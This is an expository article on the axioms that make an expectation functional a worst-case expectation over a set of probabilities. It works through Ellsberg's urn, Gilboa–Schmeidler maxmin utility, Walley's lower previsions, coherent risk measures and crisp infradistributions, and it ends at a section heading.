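# Which axioms make an expectation functional a set of probabilities, and what more general functionals express

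## Choices, gambles and the axioms

An expectation functional is a rule that assigns a single number to every uncertain payoff. The most familiar is expected value, the sum of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A more cautious rule may take the lowest expected value over several probability distributions, and other rules penalize implausible distributions or combine caution with optimism. Economists use such rules to describe choices, and statisticians use them when there is too little evidence to settle on one distribution. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents from AI alignment research, uses them in place of probabilities. Each family of rules is distinguished by a short list of conditions, called axioms. One such axiom is that adding a sure payment of 1 to a gamble raises its value by exactly 1.

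### Ellsberg's urn

Much of the subject goes back to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which described choices that reasonable people make but that no assignment of probabilities fits. The best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the chooser doesn't know, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets, each paying $100 or nothing.

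| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red-or-yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Suppose that a single probability distribution p lies behind both choices:

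- Red over black means p(red) > p(black).
- Black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow means p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), so p(black) > p(red).

The two lines contradict each other, however much the person values $100. This kind of uncertainty, which a single probability distribution does not capture, is called *ambiguity*.

Ellsberg offered the urn as a thought experiment. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews later laboratory experiments, in which students, business owners, actuaries and executives mostly showed the same aversion to unknown odds. MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20% to 50% and found the contradictory pair of choices most often at 33%, as one would expect if people compare a known chance with the middle of an unknown range. A minority of subjects prefers the unknown odds, and several experimenters found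 that the aversion shrinks considerably when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing two bets directly.

Whether people stand by the pattern on reflection matters more to the theory than how often it occurs. People differed from the start. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the classical axioms, while Jacob Marschak broke them, in Ellsberg's words, "cheerfully, even with gusto". Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms these were, also broke them when Ellsberg tested him.

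### From choices to a functional

A *state* is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world might be. The urn has three states, one for each colour the drawn ball might be. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. A *gamble* is a bounded function from states to payoffs measured in utility. An *expectation functional* I assigns a real number I(f) to every gamble f.

Measuring payoffs in dollars would mix up a person's dislike of ordinary risk with their dislike of ambiguity. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann avoided this by making the outcome in each state a lottery with known odds, like the spin of a roulette wheel, and most later work has adopted their approach. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so the colour of the ball makes no difference to it. The usual axioms of expected utility therefore apply to constant acts, and they yield a utility function u for which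 the utility of a mixture of two lotteries is the same mixture of their utilities. Only the zero and the unit of u remain to choose. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, the utility of any lottery between these two prizes is the chance of winning the $100. A payoff of 1/2 "if black" then means a fair coin flip for $100 if the ball is black.

Suppose a person ranks all acts, not only the constant ones, and that the ranking is complete (any two acts can be compared), transitive and continuous. Suppose also that if one act's lottery is at least as good as another's in every state, the first act is at least as good overall. Two acts with the same utilities in every state are then equally good, so the ranking depends only on each act's gamble. By continuity, each act has a certainty equivalent, a constant act that is exactly as good. Let I(f) be the utility of the certainty equivalent of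 f. The functional I then represents the ranking.

A ranking meets these conditions if and only if some utility function u and some monotone, normalised and continuous functional I represent it. This means that one act is at least as good as another exactly when its gamble has at least as high a value under I. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024) state this result exactly in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* and credit it to earlier work. Completeness is a substantial assumption. Representing incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of acts unranked, takes more than one number per gamble.

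For the urn, a cautious person might value each gamble by the least favourable split of the 60 unknown balls. Write a gamble as a triple of payoffs for red, black and yellow. The resulting functional is

W(r, b, y) = r/3 + (2/3) × min(b, y).

W assigns 1/3 to the red bet, 0 to black, 1/3 to red-or-yellow and 2/3 to black-or-yellow. These values reproduce the choices that no single probability fits. W is a simple case of maxmin expected utility, the worst-case rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms on preferences.

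### The axioms

In the table, f and g are gambles, c is a constant, a is any non-negative number, and α is a number between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | Condition on I | On the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | I(0) = 0 and I(1) = 1 | W(1, 1, 1) = 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 |
| Monotone | If f pays at least as much as g in every state, I(f) ≥ I(g) | W(0, 1, 1) = 2/3, above W(0, 1, 0) = 0 |
| Constant additivity | I(f + c) = I(f) + c | W(2, 1, 1) = 4/3 = W(1, 0, 0) + 1 |
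| Positive homogeneity | I(af) = aI(f) | W(3, 0, 0) = 1 = 3 × W(1, 0, 0) |
| Concavity | I(αf + (1−α)g) ≥ αI(f) + (1−α)I(g) | W(0, 1/2, 1/2) = 1/3, while the black and yellow bets average 0 |
| Quasi-concavity | I(αf + (1−α)g) is at least the smaller of I(f) and I(g) | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are each worth 1/3, their even mixture 2/3 |
| Superadditivity | I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g) | W(0, 1, 1) = 2/3, while W(0, 1, 0) + W(0, 0, 1) = 0 |
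| Additivity | I(f + g) = I(f) + I(g) | W fails: 2/3 against 0 for the same pair |
| Comonotonic additivity | I(f + g) = I(f) + I(g) if f and g are comonotonic, meaning that they never rank two states in opposite orders | W(0, 2, 1) = 2/3 = W(0, 1, 0) + W(0, 1, 1) |

Strzalecki (2013), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion*, calls constant additivity "constant absolute ambiguity aversion" and positive homogeneity "constant relative ambiguity aversion". Under the first, a person who becomes better off by the same amount in every state is just as wary of unknown odds as before. Under the second, the person's wariness stays in proportion to the stakes when they all double.

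Some of the axioms overlap. Given positive homogeneity, concavity and superadditivity are equivalent. If I is concave, then I(f + g) = 2 × I(f/2 + g/2) ≥ I(f) + I(g), and the converse follows by applying superadditivity to αf and (1−α)g. Monotonicity and constant additivity together imply continuity, as Gilboa and Schmeidler show. If two gambles f and g differ by at most d in every state, then f ≤ g + d, so I(f) ≤ I(g) + d, and the same holds with f and g exchanged.

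Normalisation, in the form given here, fixes only two values. The functional from the Anscombe–Aumann construction assigns every constant c the value c, because a constant act is its own certainty equivalent. Constant additivity has the same effect, since I(c) = I(0) + c. Without either property, a normalised and monotone functional can assign a constant some other value. For example, the cube of an ordinary expected value is normalised and monotone, but it assigns 1/8 to a sure payoff of 1/2.

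### A dictionary from preferences to functionals

The classical axiom on preferences is independence. If one act is at least as good as another, it remains so when both are mixed with any third act in the same proportion. Most alternatives to expected utility come from restricting the acts to which independence applies. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) sets out independence, certainty independence and weak certainty independence side by side.

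| Axiom on preferences | What it requires | What it gives I |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mixing two acts with the same third act never changes their ranking | Linearity |
| Certainty independence | The same, when the third act is constant | Constant additivity and positive homogeneity |
| Weak certainty independence | If two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, another constant act at the same weight leaves their ranking unchanged | Constant additivity |
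| Worst independence | Two equally good acts stay equally good when mixed with the worst outcome, whose utility is 0 | Positive homogeneity |
| Comonotonic independence | Replacing an act by its certainty equivalent inside a mixture makes no difference if the acts in the mixture are comonotonic | Comonotonic additivity |
| Uncertainty aversion | A mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either | Quasi-concavity |

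Independence implies that I is linear. It means that the mixture αf + (1−α)g stays exactly as good when we replace f with its certainty equivalent and then g with its own. The value of the mixture is therefore αI(f) + (1−α)I(g).

Certainty independence allows only the first substitution, with a constant c in place of g, which gives I(αf + (1−α)c) = αI(f) + (1−α)c. Setting c = 0 gives positive homogeneity, I(αf) = αI(f), and substituting that back into the equation gives constant additivity.

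Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, used the weaker version, which lets one constant replace another but keeps the weight α fixed. It therefore restricts how preferences respond when every payoff rises by the same amount, but not how they respond when the stakes grow.

Ellsberg's choices violate full independence, and an objection by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, which Machina and Siniscalchi recount, shows why. Raiffa used a fair coin to combine the bets into two packages. The first gives you the red bet on heads and the black-or-yellow bet on tails. The second gives you the black bet on heads and the red-or-yellow bet on tails. Both packages have a 1/2 chance of winning whatever ball is drawn, so they are the same gamble. Yet someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers the red bet to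 the black bet and the black-or-yellow bet to the red-or-yellow bet, so by independence they should prefer the first package to the second.

Raiffa thought the preferences should give way. The functional W keeps the preferences but violates independence. It assigns 0 to the black bet and 1/3 to the red-or-yellow bet, an average of 1/6, but assigns 1/2 to their even mixture. The mixture is worth more because each bet wins exactly where the other loses, so mixing them removes the ambiguity. The bets on red and on black-or-yellow already have known odds, so mixing them removes no ambiguity, and their average is already 1/2. Raiffa's objection therefore proves that Ellsberg's choices are incompatible with independence, which an ambiguity-averse person can accept.

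Anscombe and Aumann assumed that it makes no difference whether the coin is flipped before or after the draw. If it is flipped first, the person then holds either the black bet or the red-or-yellow bet, and loses whatever protection the mixture gave. Someone who thinks the mixture is a hedge only if the coin is flipped after the draw has to reject that assumption. They can still use the functionals above, provided that a mixture always means a lottery played after the state is settled.

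### Why a taste for hedging amounts to concavity

Uncertainty aversion concerns only pairs of equally good acts, so it directly yields quasi-concavity, which is weaker than concavity. For example, the cube of an expected value is quasi-concave because cubing preserves the ranking of gambles. It is not concave, because it values the even mixture of 0 and 1 at 1/8, while the average of their values is 1/2.

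Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof uses constant additivity to fill this gap. Suppose that I(f) exceeds I(g) by k.

1. Add k to g in every state. By constant additivity g + k is worth exactly as much as f.
2. By quasi-concavity, the mixture αf + (1−α)(g + k) is worth at least I(f).
3. That mixture is αf + (1−α)g with the constant (1−α)k added. Constant additivity lets the constant come out, so I(αf + (1−α)g) ≥ I(f) − (1−α)k.
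4. Since k = I(f) − I(g), the right-hand side equals αI(f) + (1−α)I(g). This is concavity.

In the urn example, let f be the red-or-yellow bet, worth 1/3, and g the black bet, worth 0. Adding 1/3 to g gives (1/3, 4/3, 1/3), whose value under W is also 1/3. An even mixture of this bet and f pays 2/3 in every state. Half of the added 1/3 is in that mixture, so subtracting 1/6 leaves the even mixture of f and g. It is worth 1/2, while the average of the values of f and g is 1/6.

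The step matters because the two axioms have very different motives. Uncertainty aversion expresses a preference for hedging, while constant additivity expresses indifference to a shift in the baseline and involves no caution. Together they make the functional concave, which neither does alone.

### The baseline: one probability

If I is normalised, monotone and additive, then I is the expected value under exactly one probability distribution. The proof is short when there are finitely many states. Let p(s) be the value of the gamble that pays 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere. Monotonicity makes each p(s) at least I(0), which is 0. These gambles add up to the constant 1, so by additivity the numbers p(s) sum to I(1) = 1, and p is a probability distribution. Additivity also fixes the value of every rational multiple of these gambles, and monotonicity then fixes the value of every irrational multiple,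 because it lies between rational multiples that are arbitrarily close to it. Every gamble is a sum of such multiples, so I(f) is the sum of f(s)p(s) over all states. The distribution is unique because the values of the one-state gambles determine p.

Positive homogeneity and constant additivity are not assumed because they follow from the assumptions. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) prove in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that additivity need only be assumed for pairs of anticomonotonic gambles. Two gambles are anticomonotonic if they never rank two states in the same order, so one tends to pay more where the other pays less. A gamble f and its negative −f are anticomonotonic, so I(−f) = −I(f). If f and g are comonotonic, then f + g and −g are anticomonotonic, so I(f + g) − I(g) = I(f), and additivity holds for comonotonic pairs too. With finitely many states, additivity for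 all pairs follows by splitting each gamble into a part that rises and a part that falls along a list of the states.

The converse restriction, which requires additivity only for comonotonic pairs, is much weaker. W satisfies it but is not an expectation, because additivity fails for two bets that hedge each other perfectly. A bet on black and a bet on red or yellow together pay 1 for certain, but W values them separately at 0 and 1/3. Anyone who defends a single probability has to defend additivity for such pairs.

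*Exchangeable lower previsions* (de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2009) summarises an older interpretation of the same contrast in terms of prices. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of subjective probability, took I(f) to be a fair price, at which a person would be equally willing to buy or sell the gamble f. Peter Walley, who developed the theory of imprecise probability, let the two prices differ, with I(f) as the highest buying price and −I(−f) as the lowest selling price. For the red bet, W gives 1/3 for both prices. For the black bet, it gives a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 2/3, and the person may decline to trade at any price in between. Requiring a single price for every gamble, as de Finetti did, restores additivity and therefore the single distribution.

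W satisfies every axiom in the list except additivity, and it is the worst-case expectation over a set of probabilities. Which of those axioms must a functional satisfy to have this form, and what forms are possible if we also drop constant additivity, positive homogeneity, concavity or monotonicity?

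## When a functional is the worst case over a set of probabilities

A functional is a worst-case expectation exactly when it is normalised, monotone, constant additive, positively homogeneous and superadditive. For every functional I with these five properties there is a set C of probability distributions such that

I(f) = min over p in C of E_p(f)

for every gamble f, where E_p(f) is the expected value of f under p. Several sets can give the same values, but only one of them is both closed and convex, meaning that it contains the limits and the mixtures of its own members. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved the theorem for preferences and published it in 1989. Statisticians had reached the same functionals earlier by way of betting prices.

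### The urn as a worst case

In Ellsberg's urn, red has probability 1/3. Black has probability b, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b. The set C contains one distribution for each value of b.

| Bet | Expected value | Lowest expected value | Value of b that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | any |
| Black | b | 0 | 0 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 2/3 |
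| Black-or-yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | any |

W takes these values, which reproduce Ellsberg's choices because the worst-case rule uses a different distribution for each bet. The worst case is an urn with no black balls for the black bet and an urn with no yellow balls for the red-or-yellow bet.

A narrower range of b can produce the same choices. If b runs from a lowest value l to a highest value u, the black bet is worth l and the red-or-yellow bet is worth 1 − u. Ellsberg's choices follow whenever l < 1/3 < u. For example, if b lies between 0.3 and 0.4, black is worth 0.3 and red-or-yellow is worth 0.6, slightly less than the 1/3 and 2/3 that the known-odds bets are worth. A person can therefore follow a worst-case rule without considering the worst physically possible urn.

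A minimum of expected values has the five properties. Adding a constant c to a gamble raises its expected value under every p by c, so the lowest expected value also rises by c. Normalisation, monotonicity and positive homogeneity carry over in the same way. Superadditivity holds because, for every p in C, E_p(f + g) = E_p(f) + E_p(g), which is at least I(f) + I(g), so the minimum I(f + g) is also at least I(f) + I(g). The inequality can be strict because I(f) and I(g) may come from different p, whereas I(f + g) uses the same p for both gambles.

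*Computable randomness is about more than probabilities* (Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman, 2020) gives an example of the effect in which no outcome has a known probability. There are three outcomes and three distributions, each of which excludes a different outcome and gives the other two probability 1/2. A gamble f that pays 1, −2 and 3 has expected values 1/2, 2 and −1/2, so I(f) = −1/2. The lowest expected value of −f is −2. The two values sum to −5/2, although f and −f together pay 0.

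### Building the set from the values

The converse is harder because the proof has to construct C from the values I(f) alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler build it one gamble at a time. For each gamble f, they find a distribution under which the expectation of f is exactly I(f) and the expectation of every other gamble g is at least I(g).

Two lemmas extend I to all bounded gambles. A ranking of acts fixes I only for gambles that take finitely many values, all within the range of the utility function. Lemma 3.3 uses positive homogeneity to remove the restriction to that range. The value of a large gamble is the value of a scaled-down copy that fits within the range, scaled back up. Lemma 3.4 uses continuity to extend I to gambles with infinitely many values. Every bounded gamble is a limit of gambles with finitely many values, and its value under I is the limit of their values.

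Lemma 3.5 contains the main argument. Fix a gamble f with I(f) > 0, and let F = f/I(f), so that I(F) = 1 by positive homogeneity. Let U be the set of gambles g with I(g) > 1. Let L be the set of gambles for which some mixture of F and the constant 1 pays at least as much in every state.

1. U and L have no gamble in common. By constant additivity and positive homogeneity, the mixture α + (1−α)F is worth α + (1−α) = 1. By monotonicity, a gamble that never pays more than this mixture is worth at most 1, so it is not in U.
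2. Both sets are convex. For U, this holds because superadditivity and positive homogeneity make I concave, so a mixture of two gambles worth more than 1 is itself worth more than 1. A separation theorem from functional analysis now applies: there are a linear function T on gambles, not zero everywhere, and a number k such that T is at least k on U and at most k on L.
3. The number k is positive. L contains every gamble whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and with each such gamble g it also contains −g. If k were 0 or less, T would be 0 or less at both g and −g, and would therefore be zero everywhere. Dividing T by k moves the threshold to 1.
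4. T(1) = 1. The constant 1 is in L, so T(1) ≤ 1. The constants slightly above 1 are in U, so T(1) ≥ 1.
5. T gives every event a non-negative value. If e pays 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, then 1 − e is in L, so T(1 − e) ≤ 1 and T(e) ≥ 0. A linear function with the properties in steps 4 and 5 is the expected value under some probability distribution p.
6. No gamble g has an expected value below I(g). If I(g) > 0, then g/I(g) plus any small positive constant is in U, so E_p(g) ≥ I(g). If I(g) ≤ 0, add a constant large enough to make the value positive, apply the same argument, and subtract the constant again.
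7. F is in L, so E_p(F) ≤ 1 and E_p(f) ≤ I(f). Together with step 6, this gives E_p(f) = I(f).

The construction gives a distribution for every gamble with a positive value. Let C be the smallest closed convex set that contains these distributions. Under every distribution in C, each gamble's expectation is at least its value under I, and for each gamble with a positive value, some distribution in C achieves equality. Constant additivity extends this equality to the remaining gambles, so I is the minimum expectation over C.

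In the urn example, let f be the red-or-yellow bet, which pays (1, 0, 1) and is worth 1/3. Then F = (3, 0, 3). F must have expected value 1 under the separating distribution, so red and yellow together have probability 1/3. Red alone has probability 1/3, so yellow has probability 0 and b = 2/3, which matches the table's distribution for this bet.

If there are infinitely many states, step 5 gives a distribution that is only finitely additive. The probability of the union of two disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for an infinite sequence of disjoint events.

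### Why there is only one closed convex set

Two different closed convex sets, C₁ and C₂, give different functionals. One of them, say C₁, contains a distribution q that is not in C₂. Again by a separation theorem, this time for a point and a closed convex set, there is a gamble g for which E_q(g) is lower than every expected value of g over C₂. The minimum over C₁ is then lower than the minimum over C₂, so the two functionals differ at g.

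For example, a smaller set for the urn, in which b runs only from 0 to 1/2, gives the same values for red, black and black-or-yellow, but gives the red-or-yellow bet a value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Convexity is essential here, because the set containing only the two extreme distributions, b = 0 and b = 2/3, gives the same values as the whole range between them.

For preferences, Gilboa and Schmeidler also need to assume that the person is not indifferent among all acts. If the person were, their utility function would be constant, and every set C would represent their ranking equally well.

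C can also be described directly, as *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2008) does. It is the set of all distributions p for which E_p(f) ≥ I(f) for every gamble f. The *lower envelope theorem* states that I(f) is the minimum of E_p(f) over this set. For the urn, two of these inequalities determine C. The red bet gives p(red) ≥ 1/3, and the black-or-yellow bet gives p(black) + p(yellow) ≥ 2/3. Together they fix p(red) at 1/3 and leave the split between black and yellow open.

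### Three axioms in place of five

De Cooman and Miranda start from a shorter list:

- I(f) ≥ inf f, where inf f is the greatest lower bound of the payoffs (with finitely many states, the lowest payoff)
- I(af) = aI(f) for every a ≥ 0
- I(f + g) ≥ I(f) + I(g)

The other properties follow in a few lines.

To show that I is monotone, suppose f pays at least as much as g in every state. Since f = g + (f − g), superadditivity gives I(f) ≥ I(g) + I(f − g). The payoffs of f − g are never negative, so I(f − g) ≥ 0 and therefore I(f) ≥ I(g).

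The axioms imply that I(c) = c for every constant c, and in particular I(1) = 1. Positive homogeneity with a = 0 gives I(0) = 0. The first axiom gives I(c) ≥ c and I(−c) ≥ −c. Superadditivity gives 0 = I(c − c) ≥ I(c) + I(−c), so I(c) ≤ −I(−c) ≤ c.

*Constant additivity.* Superadditivity gives I(f + c) ≥ I(f) + c. Applying it to f = (f + c) − c gives I(f) ≥ I(f + c) − c. Together, these give I(f + c) = I(f) + c.

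Conversely, f is everywhere at least the constant inf f, so monotonicity and constant additivity give I(f) ≥ inf f. The two lists therefore describe the same functionals.

The three axioms imply constant additivity only if they also apply to gambles with negative payoffs, which the derivation uses. Suppose there are two states and all payoffs are non-negative, and let I(x, y) = min(x, 2y). This functional satisfies all three axioms, and I(1, 1) = 1. But I(1, 0) = 0 and I(2, 1) = 2, so adding a sure payment of 1 raises the value by 2. If we allow negative payoffs, a sure loss of 1 has value I(−1, −1) = −2, which violates the first axiom.

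### Four starting points

Researchers in four fields arrived at these functionals from different directions.

| Field | What it starts from | What I(f) is |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | A ranking of acts | Maxmin expected utility |
| Imprecise probability | Prices at which a person will buy gambles | A coherent lower prevision |
| Finance | Positions that a regulator accepts | Minus the capital that the position requires |
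| Infra-Bayesianism | A functional on continuous gambles | The value under a crisp infradistribution |

The four fields use the same mathematics but have different reasons for accepting each axiom. In decision theory, constant additivity is a substantive claim about how people choose, whereas in finance it follows from the definition of a capital requirement. Agreement among the fields is therefore weaker support for the axioms than it may seem, and an objection to an axiom in one field may not apply in another.

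### Preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler assume only a ranking of acts and derive both the utility function and the set C from it. Their new axiom is certainty independence. They argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences when the mixture is with a constant act.

C then describes a person's choices, in the same way that a subjective probability does. Gilboa and Schmeidler illustrate this with another of Ellsberg's examples. Urn A has 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B has 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People are typically indifferent between the colours within each urn, but would rather bet on urn A. Suppose a person finds each bet on urn B exactly as good as a 40% chance of the prize. The bet on black then fixes the lowest probability of black in C at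 0.4, and the bet on red fixes the highest at 0.6. This range comes entirely from the person's choices, not from being told that urn B has between 40 and 60 black balls.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider reading C as the set of distributions that a statistical problem does not rule out. The worst-case rule is then the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called it "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that their axioms imply Wald's criterion, but this requires the further assumption that C is the set the problem does not rule out. The theorem proves only that some set C fits the person's choices.

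### Buying prices

In Walley's theory, the *lower prevision* of a gamble is a person's highest buying price for it, or more exactly the supremum of the prices they will pay. The person need not price every gamble. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2009) traces the theory to a 1975 paper by Peter Williams, which had limited circulation but influenced Walley's later and much better-known work.

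Suppose a person states buying prices P(f) for some gambles f. The weakest requirement on the prices is that they *avoid sure loss*, meaning that no combination of purchases at these prices loses at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Prices of 0.3 for the red bet, 0.4 for black and 0.4 for yellow violate this requirement, because buying all three bets costs 1.1 and together they always pay 1.

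*Coherence* is a stronger condition than avoiding sure loss. Prices are coherent if no combination of purchases commits the person to paying more for some gamble than the price they stated for it. Suppose the prices are 1/3 for a bet on red, 1/4 for a bet on black and 1/2 for a bet on red or black. These avoid sure loss, because giving each colour probability 1/3 makes every bet worth at least its price. But they are not coherent. Buying the first two bets costs 7/12 and gives the same payoffs as the third, so the person is committed to paying 7/12 for something they priced at 1/2.

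Pelessoni and Vicig write both conditions, and de Finetti's older one, in terms of a person's total gain G from buying some gambles and selling others, in any non-negative amounts, all at the person's stated buying prices. Each condition rules out trades that make G less than some fixed negative number in every state. The conditions differ only in how many gambles the person may have to sell: none for avoiding sure loss, one for Walley's coherence, and any number for de Finetti's condition. De Finetti's condition is reasonable if P(f) is a fair price for both buying and selling f, and it yields a single probability distribution rather than a set.

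If the prices avoid sure loss, there is a least way to extend them to all gambles, which Walley calls the *natural extension*. For a gamble g, it is the highest price to which the stated prices already commit the person:

E(g) = sup of inf [g − Σ λ_k (f_k − P(f_k))],

where the supremum is over all finite combinations of priced gambles f_k with amounts λ_k ≥ 0. The term in brackets is what remains of g after we set aside the gain from the purchases. If it is always at least s, then g is at least as good as those purchases plus a sure payment of s, so the person should pay any price below s for g.

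De Cooman and Miranda show that E(g) is also the lowest expected value of g over all distributions that respect the stated prices. W on Ellsberg's urn is an example. Suppose the person states only two prices, 1/3 for the red bet and 2/3 for the black-or-yellow bet, both of which have known odds. If a gamble pays r, b and y on red, black and yellow, all non-negative, and m is the smaller of b and y, then the gamble pays at least as much as r units of the red bet plus m units of the black-or-yellow bet. Those bets together cost r/3 + 2m/3, which is W(r, b, y). The two prices imply nothing higher, because the gamble's expected value is exactly r/3 + 2m/3 under the distribution that puts all of the 2/3 on whichever of black and yellow pays less. For the black bet, r and m are both 0, so the stated prices don't commit the person to paying anything for it.

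With finitely many states, prices can be interpreted geometrically, as Škulj (2018) illustrates in *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions*. For three states, the possible distributions form a triangle. Each stated price excludes the distributions on one side of a line, so a finite list of prices leaves a polygon, or in special cases a segment or a point. Every gamble has its lowest expected value at one of the corners. In higher dimensions the number of corners can be very large, so Škulj studies how large the error from keeping only a finite list of prices can be.

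We can derive prices from a simpler object, the set of gambles a person accepts. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (De Bock, 2018) defines coherence for such a set by four rules. A person should accept any gamble that can gain and cannot lose, and reject any that cannot gain. They should also accept any positive multiple of a gamble they accept, and the sum of any two gambles they accept. Let I(f) be the supremum of the prices s for which they accept f − s. The rule about gambles that cannot lose gives I(f) ≥ inf f, the rule about multiples gives positive homogeneity, and the rule about sums gives superadditivity. The rules about multiples and sums assume that payoffs are in a linear utility scale, so that neither the size of a bet nor the person's other bets affect whether they should accept it.

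De Cooman and Miranda point out that accepted gambles carry slightly more information than prices. If I(f) is the supremum of the prices at which a person will buy f, the person buys f at any lower price, but I(f) doesn't determine whether they also buy it at exactly I(f).

In practice, the price theory differs from maxmin expected utility mainly in how it uses the functional to guide choices. In the price theory, a gamble f is at least as good as a gamble g if the person would exchange g for f in return for any positive payment, however small. This holds when I(f − g) ≥ 0, that is, when f has at least as high an expected value as g under every distribution in C. This test is stricter than maxmin's, which is I(f) ≥ I(g). On the urn, W is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 for "red minus black" and also −1/3 for "black minus red". The price theory therefore leaves the person undecided between red and black,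 so lower previsions permit Ellsberg's choices but do not predict them. Maxmin expected utility ranks red higher, which agrees with most of Ellsberg's evidence.

De Cooman and Miranda regard this indecision as an advantage. Suppose one bet wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. Someone who knows the coin is fair has a reason to be indifferent between them, whereas someone who knows nothing about the coin merely lacks a reason to prefer either. Maxmin expected utility treats the two bets as equally good in both cases, while the price theory separates indifference from indecision. But under the price theory, an undecided person who has to choose needs a further rule.

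Williams's own contribution was to treat conditional prices from the start. The price of f conditional on an event B is the most a person would pay for f in a deal that is cancelled, with no money changing hands, if B does not happen. De Bock's definition covers these prices too, since paying s for f in such a deal means accepting the gamble that pays f − s if B happens and 0 otherwise.

### Capital reserves

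Banks and their regulators ask how much capital a risky position requires. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) starts from a set of acceptable positions and defines the risk ρ(f) of a position f as the smallest amount of cash that makes it acceptable. A riskier position has a higher ρ, which reverses the sign convention used so far, so I(f) = −ρ(f).

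Constant additivity holds because if the bank has one more unit of cash, it needs to add one unit less, so ρ(f + 1) = ρ(f) − 1. Monotonicity holds if a position that is never worse than an acceptable one is itself acceptable. The two remaining properties are positive homogeneity and subadditivity, ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g), which is superadditivity with the signs reversed. Subadditivity means that combining two positions never requires more capital than holding them separately.

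Value at Risk, the most widely used measure, lacks this last property. At a level of 5%, it is the smallest reserve that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below 5%. Two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of a loss of 1, require no capital separately, because 4% is below the limit. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above the limit, so together they require a reserve of 1. With its sign reversed, Value at Risk is monotone, constant additive and positively homogeneous, but it is not superadditive, so it can penalize diversification. It also ignores the size of sufficiently rare losses, so a loss of 1,000 with a probability of 4% would still require no capital.

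By the theorem, a coherent risk measure is the highest expected loss over a set C of distributions. If a regulator considers every default probability up to 10% for each of two loans, each loan requires a reserve of 0.1 and the two together require at most 0.2. Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions as stress tests, so C becomes a list of scenarios that people can examine and dispute. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extends the theory to several periods and reverses the sign as above, so that the functional is a position's risk-adjusted value instead of a capital charge.

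Föllmer and Weber question positive homogeneity in finance because it implies that an acceptable position remains acceptable however much it is scaled up. Without this axiom, the functional is described by a penalty on each distribution rather than by a set of distributions.

### Crisp infradistributions

In infra-Bayesianism, an *infradistribution* is a normalised, monotone and concave functional that meets two continuity conditions. It is *crisp* if

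I(c + af) = c + aI(f)

for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. Setting a = 1 gives constant additivity, and setting c = 0 gives positive homogeneity. Concavity then implies superadditivity, so all five properties hold. A crisp infradistribution is the lowest expected value over a set of probabilities, while infradistributions in general need not satisfy the equation. The set C describes an environment in which some probabilities are fixed and others are left open, and the agent evaluates its plans as if an adversary chose the distribution from C.

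With finitely many states, crisp infradistributions and coherent lower previsions are the same functionals. With infinitely many states they differ, because infra-Bayesianism uses only continuous gambles and imposes a further condition on I. For every ε > 0, there must be a compact set of states (a finite set, if the states are the natural numbers) such that whenever two gambles agree on this set, the values I assigns them differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the gambles. Roughly, all the distributions in C must place nearly all of their probability on the same compact set.

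This excludes, for example, complete ignorance about a natural number. The functional I(f) = inf f, which allows every distribution, is a coherent lower prevision but not an infradistribution. For any finite set of numbers, the constant 1 and the gamble that pays 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere agree on the set, but their values under I are 1 and 0.

In return, crisp infradistributions are easy to combine over time. If one crisp infradistribution describes the first state of an environment, and for each possible history another describes what may follow, chaining them gives a single functional on infinite histories, which is also crisp. This extends the worst-case rule from a single draw from an urn to an agent's actions over many steps.

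## What worst-case values do not reveal about the set

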